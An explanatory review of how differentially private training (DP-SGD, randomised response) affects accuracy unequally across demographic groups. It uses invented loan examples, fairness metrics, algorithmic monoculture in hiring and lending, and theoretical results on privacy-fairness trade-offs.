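# Differential privacy and unequal accuracy in hiring, education and lending

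## How private training works and how unequal accuracy is measured

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how far the output of a computation can depend on any one person's data. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, an expanded version of their 2006 paper, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016) describe a trusted server that adds random noise to each answer before an outsider sees it. Engineers have since applied the idea to machine learning, where the output is a trained model rather than a statistic. The noise usually reduces accuracy, and often reduces it more for some groups of people than for others. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, trace this pattern back to experiments in 2019. The disparity matters most where predictions help to decide who gets a job, a place in education or a loan.

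Research on this problem falls into two groups that seldom overlap. In the first, researchers train models with differential privacy on public benchmark datasets and compare the results across demographic groups. In the second, researchers examine credit scores, hiring tools and school systems in use, whose makers trained them without any formal privacy guarantee. The definitions and group measures explained here come from the first.

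### What a model can reveal about its training data

A training example unlike the others can noticeably shift a model towards fitting it. Google PAIR's *Can a Model Be Differentially Private and Fair?*, an interactive explainer, demonstrates this with two simple models that separate red dots from blue ones. Their training sets match except for one isolated dot, which is red in one set and blue in the other. After training, the two dividing lines differ greatly near that dot, so anyone who has one of the models might infer the dot's colour. If each dot represented a borrower and its colour showed whether they had defaulted, the model could reveal that borrower's default.

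An attacker can also try to find out whether a given person's record was in the training data, which researchers call membership inference. That fact alone can be damaging, for instance when the dataset contains only people who fell behind on their debts.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if they are identical except that one contains one extra record. A randomised training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

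Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one person's record can change the probability that training produces a model in any given set, such as all the models that would refuse a particular applicant. The new probability can be at most e^ε times the old one, plus a small allowance δ. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. Practitioners usually set δ below one divided by the number of records. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called "pure" differential privacy.

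The factor e^ε is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 148 when ε is 5. De Fondeville (2026), in *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off*, interprets it as the largest factor by which an attacker's belief about a person's membership can grow. Bayes' rule gives a more exact bound. If the attacker knows every record except one and suspects with probability p that the target is in the data, that probability can rise to at most p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε) after the attacker sees the model. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) also adapts this bound to cases where δ is above zero. At ε = 1, a suspicion of 50% can rise to 73%, and one of 10% to 23%. At ε = 5, they can rise to 99% and 94%.

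Ted's blog explainer, *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, uses that jump from 10% to 94% to show how quickly large budgets become alarming. But *How to DP-fy ML*, a guide for practitioners by Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), says that a budget of 1 or less gives strong privacy and that anything up to 10 is reasonable for many applications. It points to real deployments and to tests in which realistic attacks fell well short of the theoretical maximum.

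Part of the disagreement comes from how people report ε. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) treats the attack as a statistical test. If the attacker wrongly flags a share α of the people who were not in the data, then under pure differential privacy the attack can catch at most the smaller of e^ε α and 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − α) of those who were. When α is 1%, this limit is 2.7% at ε = 1 and 99.3% at ε = 5, so the second guarantee barely restricts the attack. But private training normally uses Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, and a single pair of ε and δ is a poor summary of the protection that noise gives. For one plain release with Gaussian noise, reported as ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, the exact formulas give a limit near 11%. The paper's own example is the 2020 US Census, whose published ε of 19.61 restricts an attacker at the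 same 1% error rate about as tightly as a pure ε of 4.25. A reported ε of 5 therefore guarantees little by itself, but the actual protection may be considerably stronger.

Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, instead start with how much an attacker may learn and then solve for ε. If an organisation would let an attacker's suspicion grow from 10% to at most 25%, it is letting the odds triple, from 1:9 to 1:3. Its privacy budget ε is therefore the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

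The guarantee has limits that matter in lending and hiring. It covers what a person's own record adds, not what general patterns imply about them. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, a smoker. If a private study links smoking to lung disease, an observer can conclude that Alice is at high risk whether or not she took part. Similarly, a private credit model can still count against all renters if renters in the data defaulted more often. The guarantee also applies to a unit, usually one record. If a borrower has five loans in the data and the lender protects each loan at ε = 1, the protection for the borrower as a person weakens to ε = 5.

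### One step of DP-SGD

The standard way to train a model with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), in the form given by *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016). Ordinary training repeats a small step thousands of times. It takes a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is a list of numbers showing how the error on that example would change with each of the model's parameters. It then averages the gradients and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. DP-SGD changes what happens between computing the gradients and moving the parameters. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) still uses the 2016 formulas.

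As an example, suppose a model has two parameters and a batch contains two borrowers. One borrower is typical and has gradient (0.3, 0.4). The other is unlike most of the data and the model predicts them badly, so they have a large gradient of (−2.4, 3.2). The gradients' lengths are 0.5 and 4, by Pythagoras.

DP-SGD first clips the gradients. It multiplies any gradient longer than a maximum length C, which the engineer has set to 1 here, by C divided by the gradient's length. The typical borrower's gradient is short enough to stay the same, but the unusual borrower's shrinks to a quarter of its length and becomes (−0.6, 0.8). The two gradients now add up to (−0.3, 1.2).

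DP-SGD then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each number in the sum. Let the noise multiplier σ be 1, and suppose the noise drawn is (0.5, −0.8). The noisy sum is (0.2, 0.4), and the average over two borrowers is (0.1, 0.2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters change by (−0.01, −0.02).

Without privacy, the parameters would have moved by (0.105, −0.18). The private step was much shorter, and the first parameter moved in the wrong direction. Clipping caused part of this difference by cutting the move to (0.015, −0.06) before any noise was added, and all of that cut came from the unusual borrower's contribution.

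Clipping and noise together provide the privacy. After clipping, no borrower can change the sum by more than 1, and the noise has a typical size of 1, so an observer cannot tell with confidence whether any one borrower was in the batch. In a batch of 1,000, the noise in the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.001. This is one reason Ponomareva and colleagues expect private models to come close to ordinary ones when data and computing power are plentiful. Larger batches do not reduce the effect of clipping, because a gradient that DP-SGD cuts to a quarter of its size stays at a quarter however many other borrowers are in the batch.

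Every training step uses some of the privacy budget, so the engineer has to track the total. Abadi and colleagues calculate it for a run of 10,000 steps, each on a random 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. The best general method available at the time gave a bound of ε ≈ 9.34. Their own method, which follows the noise more closely, gave a tighter bound of 1.26 for the same training run.

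### Noise before collection

DP-SGD assumes that a trusted party holds the raw records. Local differential privacy removes that assumption by having each person randomise their own record before sharing it. The classic technique is randomised response. In a survey on loan defaults, for example, each respondent secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer yes for heads or no for tails. A person who has defaulted therefore says yes with probability 75%, and a person who has not says yes with probability 25%. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

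Analysts can still recover the overall rate. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second coin, which leaves 150 real yeses among 500 real answers, or 30%. But the coin flips make the estimate rough. With 1,000 respondents, the estimated number of defaulters has a standard deviation of about 27 people. If a trusted server instead adds noise once to the true count, using the method of Dwork and colleagues, the standard deviation is only about 1.3 for the same ε.

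Because the noise enters at such different points and in such different amounts, a finding about groups under DP-SGD may not hold for local differential privacy. It also may not hold when an agency publishes noisy statistics and officials use them to allocate money, a setting that *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2022) treats separately.

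### Measuring the gap between groups

The ten loan applicants below are invented. Each score is the model's estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay, and the lender approves anyone at 0.5 or above. The table also shows whether refused applicants would have repaid, which no real lender knows.

| Applicant | Would repay? | Score without privacy | Score with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
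| A2 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| A3 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A4 | No | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A5 | No | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B1 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B2 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B3 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B4 | No | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B5 | No | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Only one decision changes. The private model approves B4, who will not repay.

The accuracy gap is the difference between the groups' shares of correct decisions. Without privacy, the model gets four of five right in each group, so the gap is zero. With privacy, it gets only three right in group B, so the gap is 20 percentage points.

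The selection rate gap is the difference between the groups in the share of people who receive the favourable prediction, here an approval. It starts at 40 percentage points (80% of group A against 40% of group B) and falls to 20 because group B now has one more approval.

The equalized odds gap is the difference between the groups' false positive rates or between their false negative rates, whichever is larger. A false positive is an approval for someone who will not repay, and a false negative is a refusal for someone who would have. Without privacy, the false positive rates are 50% and 0% and the false negative rates are 0% and 33%, so the gap is 50 points. With privacy, both false positive rates are 50% and the false negative rates are unchanged, so the gap is 33 points.

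AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks applicants, regardless of the approval threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen repayer scores higher than a randomly chosen defaulter. Without privacy, both groups have a perfect AUC of 1. With privacy, B4 scores higher than B3, so one of the six repayer-defaulter pairs in group B is in the wrong order and the group's AUC drops to 0.83.

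So one changed approval has made the model worse by two measures and better by two others. Suppose private training had instead lowered every score in group B by 0.2 and left group A's scores unchanged. The accuracy gap would again be 20 points, now because the lender refuses B2, a good borrower. The selection rate gap would grow to 60 points, and the AUC gap would stay at zero because the ranking within each group would not change. The same accuracy gap can therefore result from making bad loans to a group or from refusing its good borrowers.

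Measures of unequal accuracy can disagree on real data too. Demelius and colleagues trained models on benchmark datasets without DP-SGD and with it at ε = 5. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, privacy significantly widened the gap between women and men in accuracy but not in AUC. On ACSEmployment, a dataset for predicting employment status, it significantly widened the gap between people with and without vision difficulties in AUC but not in accuracy. *SoK*, a 2025 survey by Yao and Juarez, expresses all such measures as the value of a performance metric for one group minus its value for the other. It attributes results that seem to contradict each other to differences in metrics, privacy methods and experimental settings.

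Theoretical work mostly uses excessive risk. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens* (Tran, Dinh and Fioretto, 2021) defines a group's excessive risk as the private model's expected loss on that group's data, averaged over the random noise, minus the loss of the best non-private model on the same data. Loss is whatever penalty the training minimises. If the penalty is squared error and the single private model in the table stands in for the average over many, group A's loss rises from 0.108 to 0.128 and group B's from 0.138 to 0.198, so their excessive risks are 0.02 and 0.06. The paper calls a private model fair when every group's excessive risk equals the population's. The population's excessive risk here is 0.04, which puts both groups 0.02 away from it. Because this gap is an absolute value, it shows that the groups differ but not which one lost more.

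### An unfair model, or a model that privacy made less fair

Group B's loss was already higher before anyone added noise (0.138 against 0.108), and excessive risk excludes that difference by design. It measures only whether privacy made things worse, not whether the resulting model is fair, and papers often conflate the two.

The results in the table depend on the measure. Privacy halved the gap in selection rates from 40 points to 20, so the privacy-induced gap is minus 20 points, even though the private model still treats the groups unequally. The non-private model had no accuracy gap, so privacy caused all of the accuracy gap in the private model. Demelius and colleagues similarly argue that comparing a private model with its non-private counterpart isolates the effect of the algorithm, but that the eventual aim has to be a private model that is fair overall.

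A gap can also shrink because the model has become less useful. Ponomareva and colleagues note that at ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data. Such a model might give everyone the same passing score. In the table, that would reduce the gaps in accuracy, selection rate, equalized odds and AUC to zero, but four out of ten loans would be bad.

The distinction also limits what each body of research can prove. An audit of a deployed credit score can find an existing gap, but it cannot measure a privacy-induced gap without a private version of the same score for comparison. A benchmark experiment can precisely measure the privacy-induced gap, but on data that no lender used to make decisions.

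In law, "disparate impact" refers to a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. Papers on private training, including those of Tran and colleagues and of Demelius and colleagues, use the phrase for an unequal loss in accuracy or another performance measure. The private model in the table has a disparate impact in the papers' sense, because only group B lost accuracy. But it refuses fewer people in group B than the model it replaced, so a legal complaint about refusals would be harder to bring.

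## Why errors in hiring, education and lending weigh more

Yao and Juarez consider unequal accuracy under differential privacy especially worrying in areas like employment, education and lending, where biased decisions can "undermine the life prospects of affected individuals". They make this claim in one sentence of their introduction, and their citations support it only indirectly. To show that some groups already receive worse predictions, they cite studies of face analysis, hate speech detection and health care, plus a general survey of bias in machine learning. For the three sectors, they rely on Barocas and Selbst (2016), whose law review essay *Big Data's Disparate Impact* explains how employers' models can discriminate without anyone intending it, and why US employment law may fail to stop them. The essay appeared three years before the first experiments on private training and group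 accuracy. It concentrates on employment and applies to lending and education only by analogy.

One mechanism that Barocas and Selbst describe does resemble the problem with private training. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) explains it to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Suppose a firm has many successful young employees and a few successful older ones with different credentials. A model trained on the firm's records will give weight to the young employees' traits and is unlikely to give as much to the traits of the older employees. Ordinary training already has this weakness, and DP-SGD could plausibly make it worse because gradient clipping reduces the influence of records that do not fit the common pattern.

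Barocas and Selbst also describe employers who rely heavily on the reputation of an applicant's university and so overlook capable people who studied elsewhere. Members of some protected groups graduate from prestigious universities less often, so these employers assess them less accurately and may wrongly pass them over more often. The extra information needed for equal accuracy may be too expensive for most employers. This loss of accuracy comes from missing information, so it would occur even without privacy protection.

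An accurate model can also be discriminatory. Evolv, which predicted employee turnover, found that distance from home to work was one of the best predictors, but left it out because segregated housing can tie distance to race.

### A count of wrongful refusals

In a hypothetical lending market, 80,000 applicants would repay a loan, 72,000 from a majority group and 8,000 from a minority. If a switch to private training lowers their approval rate by 2 percentage points in the majority and 7 in the minority, the lender wrongly refuses 1,440 more people in the majority and 560 more in the minority.

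Creditworthy minority applicants are 3.5 times as likely to be newly refused as creditworthy majority applicants (7% against 2%). The minority makes up 10% of creditworthy applicants but receives 28% of the new refusals. The majority still receives most of them because it is nine times as large. The overall approval rate of creditworthy applicants drops by only 2.5 points, an average that hides the difference between the groups. If both groups had lost 2.5 points, there would still have been 2,000 new refusals, but only 200 would have been in the minority. The uneven effect therefore shifts 360 refusals from the majority to the minority.

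The number of errors doesn't measure how much harm each one does. If all 560 people got the same loan from another lender the next day, they would lose very little. The case for giving these sectors special weight depends on what happens after a refusal.

### What a refusal closes off

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) treats screening decisions as bottlenecks, because someone who cannot get past one may lose access to many later opportunities. A first job provides the experience the next employer asks for, and some professions admit only people with a particular degree. *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025) notes that mortgages made up $12 trillion of the $17 trillion that US households owed at the end of 2022. Unequal access to mortgages can lead to unequal home ownership, and therefore to unequal wealth.

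Refusals can also make later predictions worse. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, note that credit reports often hold less data on historically disadvantaged groups because those groups had less access to credit. Shorter records make scores less reliable. A wrongful refusal therefore leaves the applicant with less evidence to show the next lender.

These are good reasons to expect lasting harm, but they apply more to some decisions in employment, education and lending than to others. A person refused a store card loses much less than one refused a mortgage, and a rejected job applicant may have an equally good offer elsewhere.

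### Mistakes that leave no trace

A rejected applicant usually cannot tell a mistake from a fair decision, whereas a phone's owner knows at once when it fails to recognise their face. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) retell the case of Kyle Behm, whom one employer after another turned down. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Barocas and Selbst write that when discrimination emerges from the data without anyone choosing it, even an investigator may struggle to find its source.

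The lender often does not know about the mistake either. It can count defaults among the people it approved, but it has no repayment record for anyone it refused. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Among the ten invented applicants in the previous section, the private model wrongly approved B4 and wrongly refused B3. The lender will see B4 default and can use that to improve its next model, but it will never see that B3 would have repaid.

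Caro and colleagues argue that lenders also have little incentive to find such mistakes. A default costs the lender money, whereas most of the harm from refusing a good borrower falls on others. Small groups may also be less profitable to serve and more expensive to model well. Inaccurate decisions also add noise to the data that will train future models, which can make later decisions less accurate too.

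Hiring tools can also fail to learn from wrongful rejections. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vendor pymetrics built models from applicants' behaviour in online games. For each client, it used at least 50 current employees in the role as good examples and random profiles from its database as bad ones. An applicant the employer had wrongly rejected could not become one of that employer's good examples.

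In education, missing outcomes are a serious problem for admissions and a smaller one for early warnings that enrolled students may fail. A university never sees how the applicants it rejects would have done there, whereas a school sees the results of all its enrolled students, although any extra help it gives them may change those results.

Elzayn and colleagues found a partial way around the problem in mortgage lending. They looked for people who had sent nearly identical applications to more than one lender. If one lender approved the loan and the borrower did not fall 90 days behind within two years, a refusal from another lender looks like a mistake. The data has no personal identifiers, so they matched applications with a clustering algorithm, and they estimate that more than 92% of the clusters represent a single person. This method can detect wrongful refusals that the refusing lender's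 own records cannot show. But it covers only people who eventually got a loan, so it misses anyone whom every lender wrongly refused, and those refusals may be the most harmful errors.

### One model, many employers

Someone rejected by one lender or employer gets no second chance by applying to another that uses the same model. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call decision-makers' reliance on the same or similar systems "algorithmic monoculture". They say it can lead to "outcome homogenization", in which the same people receive bad outcomes from every decision-maker.

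In the invented lending market, suppose that the new refusals are the only wrongful ones and that every creditworthy applicant tries three lenders. If the lenders make mistakes independently, all three will refuse about 3 of the 8,000 minority applicants and, on average, fewer than 1 of the 72,000 majority applicants. If they share a model, all three will refuse 560 minority applicants and 1,440 majority applicants. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues measure this effect by dividing the observed rate at which people fail everywhere by the rate that independent mistakes would produce. A ratio of 1 means that people fail everywhere no more often than they would by chance. For minority applicants facing the shared model, the ratio is about 200.

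Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues trained sets of models without differential privacy, either on the same records or on separate samples from the same source. Models that shared records generally failed the same individuals more often, even though their overall error rates were nearly identical. In the census data, sharing records did little to concentrate errors on particular racial groups. The models in each set also had different tasks, such as predicting employment and health insurance, unlike three lenders assessing one loan. Results were mixed when the researchers adapted large pre-trained models to several tasks. On photographs, the models that shared no pre-trained model failed the same people most often.

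Evidence from real hiring is more direct. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had assessed for 156 employers. Employers shared 42 of the models, so an applicant rejected at one firm could automatically be rejected at another. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applicants to a position. If those decisions had been independent, well under 0.1% of these people would have been rejected for all ten, though this comparison is rough because rejection rates differ between positions. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms, and the share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce.

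But repeated rejections are not necessarily errors, since some people may have been poor candidates for all ten positions. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues did not test whether the games predict job performance. They did calculate that if everyone had applied everywhere, at least one model would have recommended each applicant. In practice, most people in the data applied to only one position. Applicants would have had to submit 25 applications to bring their chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

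Hedden and Raghavan raise a more basic objection, which is that sharing an algorithm affects who misses out on a job but doesn't change how many people do. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. When they do share one, the runner-up at one firm can be the first choice at the next, because the first firm's hire has left the pool. They also doubt that sharing a model makes the exclusion of an entire racial or other social group more likely in general, since that depends on what one assumes about the algorithms' biases. A shared model could even make discrimination easier to find and fix, because everyone's outcome depends on one ranking.

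The objection works well for jobs and university places, because their numbers are roughly fixed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that it fails if firms accept everyone above a fixed score. Much consumer lending looks more like that, because approving one borrower does not usually prevent another from getting a loan. Errors from a shared model could therefore reduce the total number of good loans, which makes the argument from repetition stronger in lending than in hiring. Even in hiring, it may matter who misses out, because a group can lose many jobs to a biased ranking without losing all of them.

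Employers can also share a model without sharing a vendor. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in large language models to unequal rates of exclusion across employers.

Differential privacy could either spread errors across different applicants or repeat them for the same ones. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) shows that the randomness in private training can make individual decisions more arbitrary, in addition to any loss of accuracy. If three lenders each train a private model, each adds its own noise, and an applicant refused by one lender because of that noise may succeed at another. If they buy one private model from a vendor, the same noise affects the applicant's result at all three. Clipping could repeat errors even across separately trained models, since all three could give too little weight to the same kind of unusual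 borrower. Neither of the studies by Bommasani and colleagues examined private models, so the size of these effects is still unknown.

### Whether equal accuracy is the right aim

The argument so far assumes that wrongful refusals are the errors to worry about. Caro and colleagues defend a version of this view with a hypothetical lender that uses accurate scores for one group and coin flips for another. It approves half of each group, but creditworthy people in the second group have only an even chance of a loan. Caro and colleagues call this "differential validity", meaning that a score or decision predicts the real outcome less well for one group than for another.

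Comparing approval rates can miss this harm. If the lender in the invented market refused 560 more good minority borrowers and approved 560 more bad ones, the minority's approval rate would not change.

No single measure is enough to judge fairness. Caro and colleagues accept that making scores equally valid can widen the gap in approvals. Elzayn and colleagues applied six definitions of fairness to US mortgages, and their conclusions differed markedly depending on the definition. By one measure, lenders seemed slightly more lenient towards Black applicants at the margin of approval, but by another they were more likely to refuse Black applicants who went on to repay.

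An error can also favour the applicant. When credit scores become noisier, some end up too high, and those applicants get loans or interest rates that accurate scores would have denied them. These gains go to different people, so they do not compensate the creditworthy borrowers who are refused.

A wrongly granted loan can also harm the borrower. Caro and colleagues point out that borrowers who cannot repay face serious consequences, which can include jail in places with especially aggressive debt collection. The count of 2,000 wrongful refusals leaves this harm out. If private training also leads a lender to approve more people who will default, a full account has to include wrongful approvals as well as wrongful refusals.

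### The rival claims of medicine and policing

Each of these reasons also applies outside hiring, education and lending. Yao and Juarez begin with health care, finance and criminal justice as fields that handle sensitive personal data. *Algorithmic Pluralism* lists employment, health care, lending and criminal justice as areas where shared screening systems are increasingly common.

A missed diagnosis can kill, which makes it worse than almost any refused loan. But the illness often becomes apparent later, so doctors may discover the mistake. In criminal justice, as in hiring, education and lending, some outcomes are never observed. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never learns whether that person would have stayed out of trouble if released. The defendant also loses their liberty and may lose a job as a result.

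These reasons support giving an error in a loan or job decision more weight than the same error in many of the benchmark tasks used to study private training, such as recognising handwritten digits. They do not support giving errors in hiring, education and lending more weight than errors in medicine or policing. They also suggest that the most concerning decisions are those that are hard to reverse, that leave no record of the mistake and that other institutions are likely to repeat.

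## Mathematical results on when privacy costs some groups more

Privacy noise can affect small groups more than large ones. Suppose an analyst publishes each group's average of a value between 0 and 1, such as the share of borrowers who repaid, at ε = 1. Changing one person's value can change a group's total by at most 1, so the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.41 to the total and divides by the number of people. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of about 0.00014 in a group of 10,000 and 0.0071, or fifty times as much, in a group of 200.

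Even the larger figure, 0.7 percentage points, is small compared with the ordinary sampling error in a group of 200, which is about 3.5 points for a rate near 50%. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, while privacy noise is inversely proportional to the size itself. Privacy noise is therefore the larger error only in groups of fewer than about 8 people at ε = 1, or up to about 800 at ε = 0.1.

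Second, suppose a lender approves anyone with a score of at least 0.5, and privacy noise raises the cutoff to 0.52. Two groups have 1,000 applicants each, but group A has 10 people with scores between 0.50 and 0.52 and group B has 50. The lender now refuses another 1% of group A and 5% of group B, although the groups are the same size.

However, these changed decisions may hardly affect accuracy. If the scores are right, almost half of those 60 people would have defaulted, so refusing them corrects nearly as many mistakes as it creates. At a cutoff of 0.9, about nine in ten of the newly refused people would have repaid, so most of those refusals would be mistakes. A proof that privacy changes decisions therefore does not always prove that it reduces accuracy.

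The results that follow all concern private training. None of them analyses a hiring, education or lending system in use.

### What privacy rules out

In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) concluded that no learning algorithm can satisfy pure differential privacy, always meet the equal opportunity standard exactly and still be more accurate than a rule that gives everyone the same answer. Equal opportunity is a fairness standard that, in lending, requires creditworthy people in every group to have the same chance of approval.

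Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in an earlier proof. That proof took a fair classifier and constructed a slightly different population on which it was supposed to be unfair, but the classifier still approves every creditworthy person in both groups of that population. Agarwal then proved a stronger result by a different method. It covers most common definitions of group fairness and rules out even approximate fairness if the algorithm has to guarantee it every time.

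The proof uses the definition of pure differential privacy, under which the probability of producing a given model can differ by at most a factor of e^ε between neighbouring datasets. If that probability is above zero for one dataset, it must be above zero for every neighbouring dataset. Changing one record at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so a model that can be produced from one dataset can be produced from all of them. An algorithm that always produces fair models can therefore produce only models that would be fair in every possible population.

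Only a model that approves everyone or refuses everyone passes that test. Any other model must refuse some person in one group and approve some person in the other. That model would be grossly unfair in a population where nearly everyone in the first group resembles the refused person and would repay, while nearly everyone in the second resembles the approved person and would default.

The argument does not depend on ε, so the conclusion is the same at ε = 0.1 and ε = 1,000. The theorem shows that no absolute guarantee of fairness is possible, but it does not estimate how large the gap will be.

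Cummings and colleagues also proved that a slightly weaker guarantee is possible. With enough data, an algorithm can be private and accurate and come close to equal opportunity with high probability. Fioretto and colleagues explain that the algorithm uses the exponential mechanism, which picks among candidate models at random but strongly favours those with better scores.

A simplified example shows why the amount of data matters. Suppose two candidate models differ only in their equal opportunity gap, which is 10 points wider for one of them, and the mechanism scores them on this gap at ε = 1. If the smaller group has 20 creditworthy borrowers, one record can move the gap by about 5 points, and the mechanism is 0.37 times as likely to choose the worse model as the better one. With 200 creditworthy borrowers, one record can move the gap by half a point, and the ratio drops to 0.00005. The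 unfair model always has some chance of being selected, as Agarwal's proof requires, but with more data that chance becomes tiny.

The argument also fails when δ is above zero, because an algorithm can then produce a model from one dataset that it could never produce from a neighbouring one. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) presents two algorithms designed to provide both this looser form of privacy and equalized odds.

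### Populations with many tiny subgroups

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, criticise the earlier impossibility results for depending on pure privacy and on algorithms that are always fair. They examine how unfairness changes with ε and with the distribution of the population, focusing on populations with a few common subgroups and many rare ones. For example, in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, many combinations of the 40 recorded attributes appear only once among 160,000 training images. A lender's rare subgroups might include self-employed borrowers with a foreign credit history and a first mortgage.

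Their central lemma is that a private algorithm cannot learn reliably about a subgroup with fewer than about (ln 2)/ε records, provided δ is small enough. At ε = 0.1, the threshold is about seven records. If there are two equally likely labels, the algorithm mislabels such a subgroup with a probability of more than one in six.

Suppose δ is zero, ε is 0.1 and a subgroup has six records. Reversing all six labels can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.6, or about 1.8. If the algorithm has a 60% chance of approving the subgroup when all six records show repayment, it must still have at least about a 33% chance of approving it when all six show default.

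At ε = 1 the threshold falls below one record, so the lemma covers only subgroups that are missing from the data, and any method has to guess their labels. The lemma also assumes that other subgroups' labels give no information about a subgroup's own. In practice, lenders can learn something about unusual borrowers from ordinary ones, for example that missed payments are a bad sign for both.

Sanyal and colleagues use this lemma to derive a minimum gap between the error in the tail and the error in the whole population, for private algorithms that are accurate on the common subgroups. With two equally likely labels and 20% of people in the tail, this minimum can approach 13 percentage points as privacy becomes stricter and the tail subgroups become rarer. Another of their theorems describes populations with a gap of at least 50 points and very low overall error, but it assumes an algorithm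 that never errs on any subgroup with two or more records. The lemma shows that no algorithm can do this at ε = 0.1 when the labels are independent.

Privacy may have caused only part of these gaps in the private model. *How unfair is private learning?* gives a worked example with 100,000 records. Eight common subgroups each make up 10% of the population, and 100,000 rare ones share the remaining 20%. To achieve ε = 0.1, the algorithm flips each label with probability 47.5% and then takes a majority vote within each subgroup. It guesses the label for any subgroup missing from the records.

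About 82% of the rare subgroups never appear in the data, so the error rate in the tail would be about 41% even without the label flips. With them, it is about 50%. The gap between the tail and the whole population grows from 33 points to 40, so privacy accounts for about 7 of those 40 points.

Strict enough privacy can narrow the gap by making the algorithm fail on common subgroups too. In this example, the theorem on this effect applies at an ε of around 0.00008, far below the privacy budgets practitioners normally use.

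### Separate costs of clipping and noise

The impossibility results apply to any private algorithm. Tran and colleagues instead examined DP-SGD and asked how one training step changes each group's expected loss. They used a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss from its slope and curvature at the current parameters. Compared with an ordinary step, a private step adds two terms to the expected loss of group a:

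Clipping term = η (g_a · g − g_a · ḡ) + (η²/2) (E[ḡ_Bᵀ H_a ḡ_B] − E[g_Bᵀ H_a g_B])

Noise term = (η²/2) Tr(H_a) C²σ²

η is the learning rate, g_a is the group's average gradient, g is the average over all the data and ḡ is that average after clipping. The subscript B marks averages over a random batch. The Hessian H_a is a matrix that describes how sharply the group's loss curves, and its trace Tr(H_a) is the sum of the curvature for all the parameters. C is the clipping threshold and σ is the noise multiplier. Together, the two terms are the group's excessive risk from that step.

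The two borrowers from the earlier DP-SGD example, each treated as a group, show how the clipping term works. Their average gradient was (−1.05, 1.8) before clipping and (−0.15, 0.6) after it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first part of the clipping term is 0.021 for the typical borrower and 0.6 for the unusual one. By this approximation, the increase in loss from clipping is nearly 29 times as large for the unusual borrower.

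The noise term depends on curvature, which depends partly on distance to the decision boundary. For a common type of classifier, each person's contribution to the trace is proportional to the squared length of their input vector (the list of numbers that describes them) and to one minus the sum of the squared predicted probabilities. With two outcomes, this second factor is 0.5 for an applicant with a predicted repayment chance of 50% and 0.095 for one at 95%. If their input vectors are equally long, the first applicant is therefore about five times as exposed to noise.

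The formula assumes the noise is added after the gradients are averaged. Standard DP-SGD adds it before averaging, so the noise term is also divided by the square of the batch size.

These formulas do not imply that a historically disadvantaged group always loses the most accuracy. For example, if a lender enters income in dollars without rescaling it, the highest earners have the input vectors with the largest norms and may lose the most accuracy.

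Tran and colleagues also give a very strict condition that guarantees a larger clipping term for one of two groups. If that group makes up 10% of the data, its average gradient must be longer than 24 times the other group's plus 26 times the clipping threshold. Smaller differences may still cause unequal losses, but this theorem does not prove it. The theorem also assumes a smooth, convex loss (roughly, one shaped like a bowl), which neural networks generally don't have. In their experiments, the same patterns often appeared when these assumptions did not hold, and a group's share of the data mattered less than its gradients.

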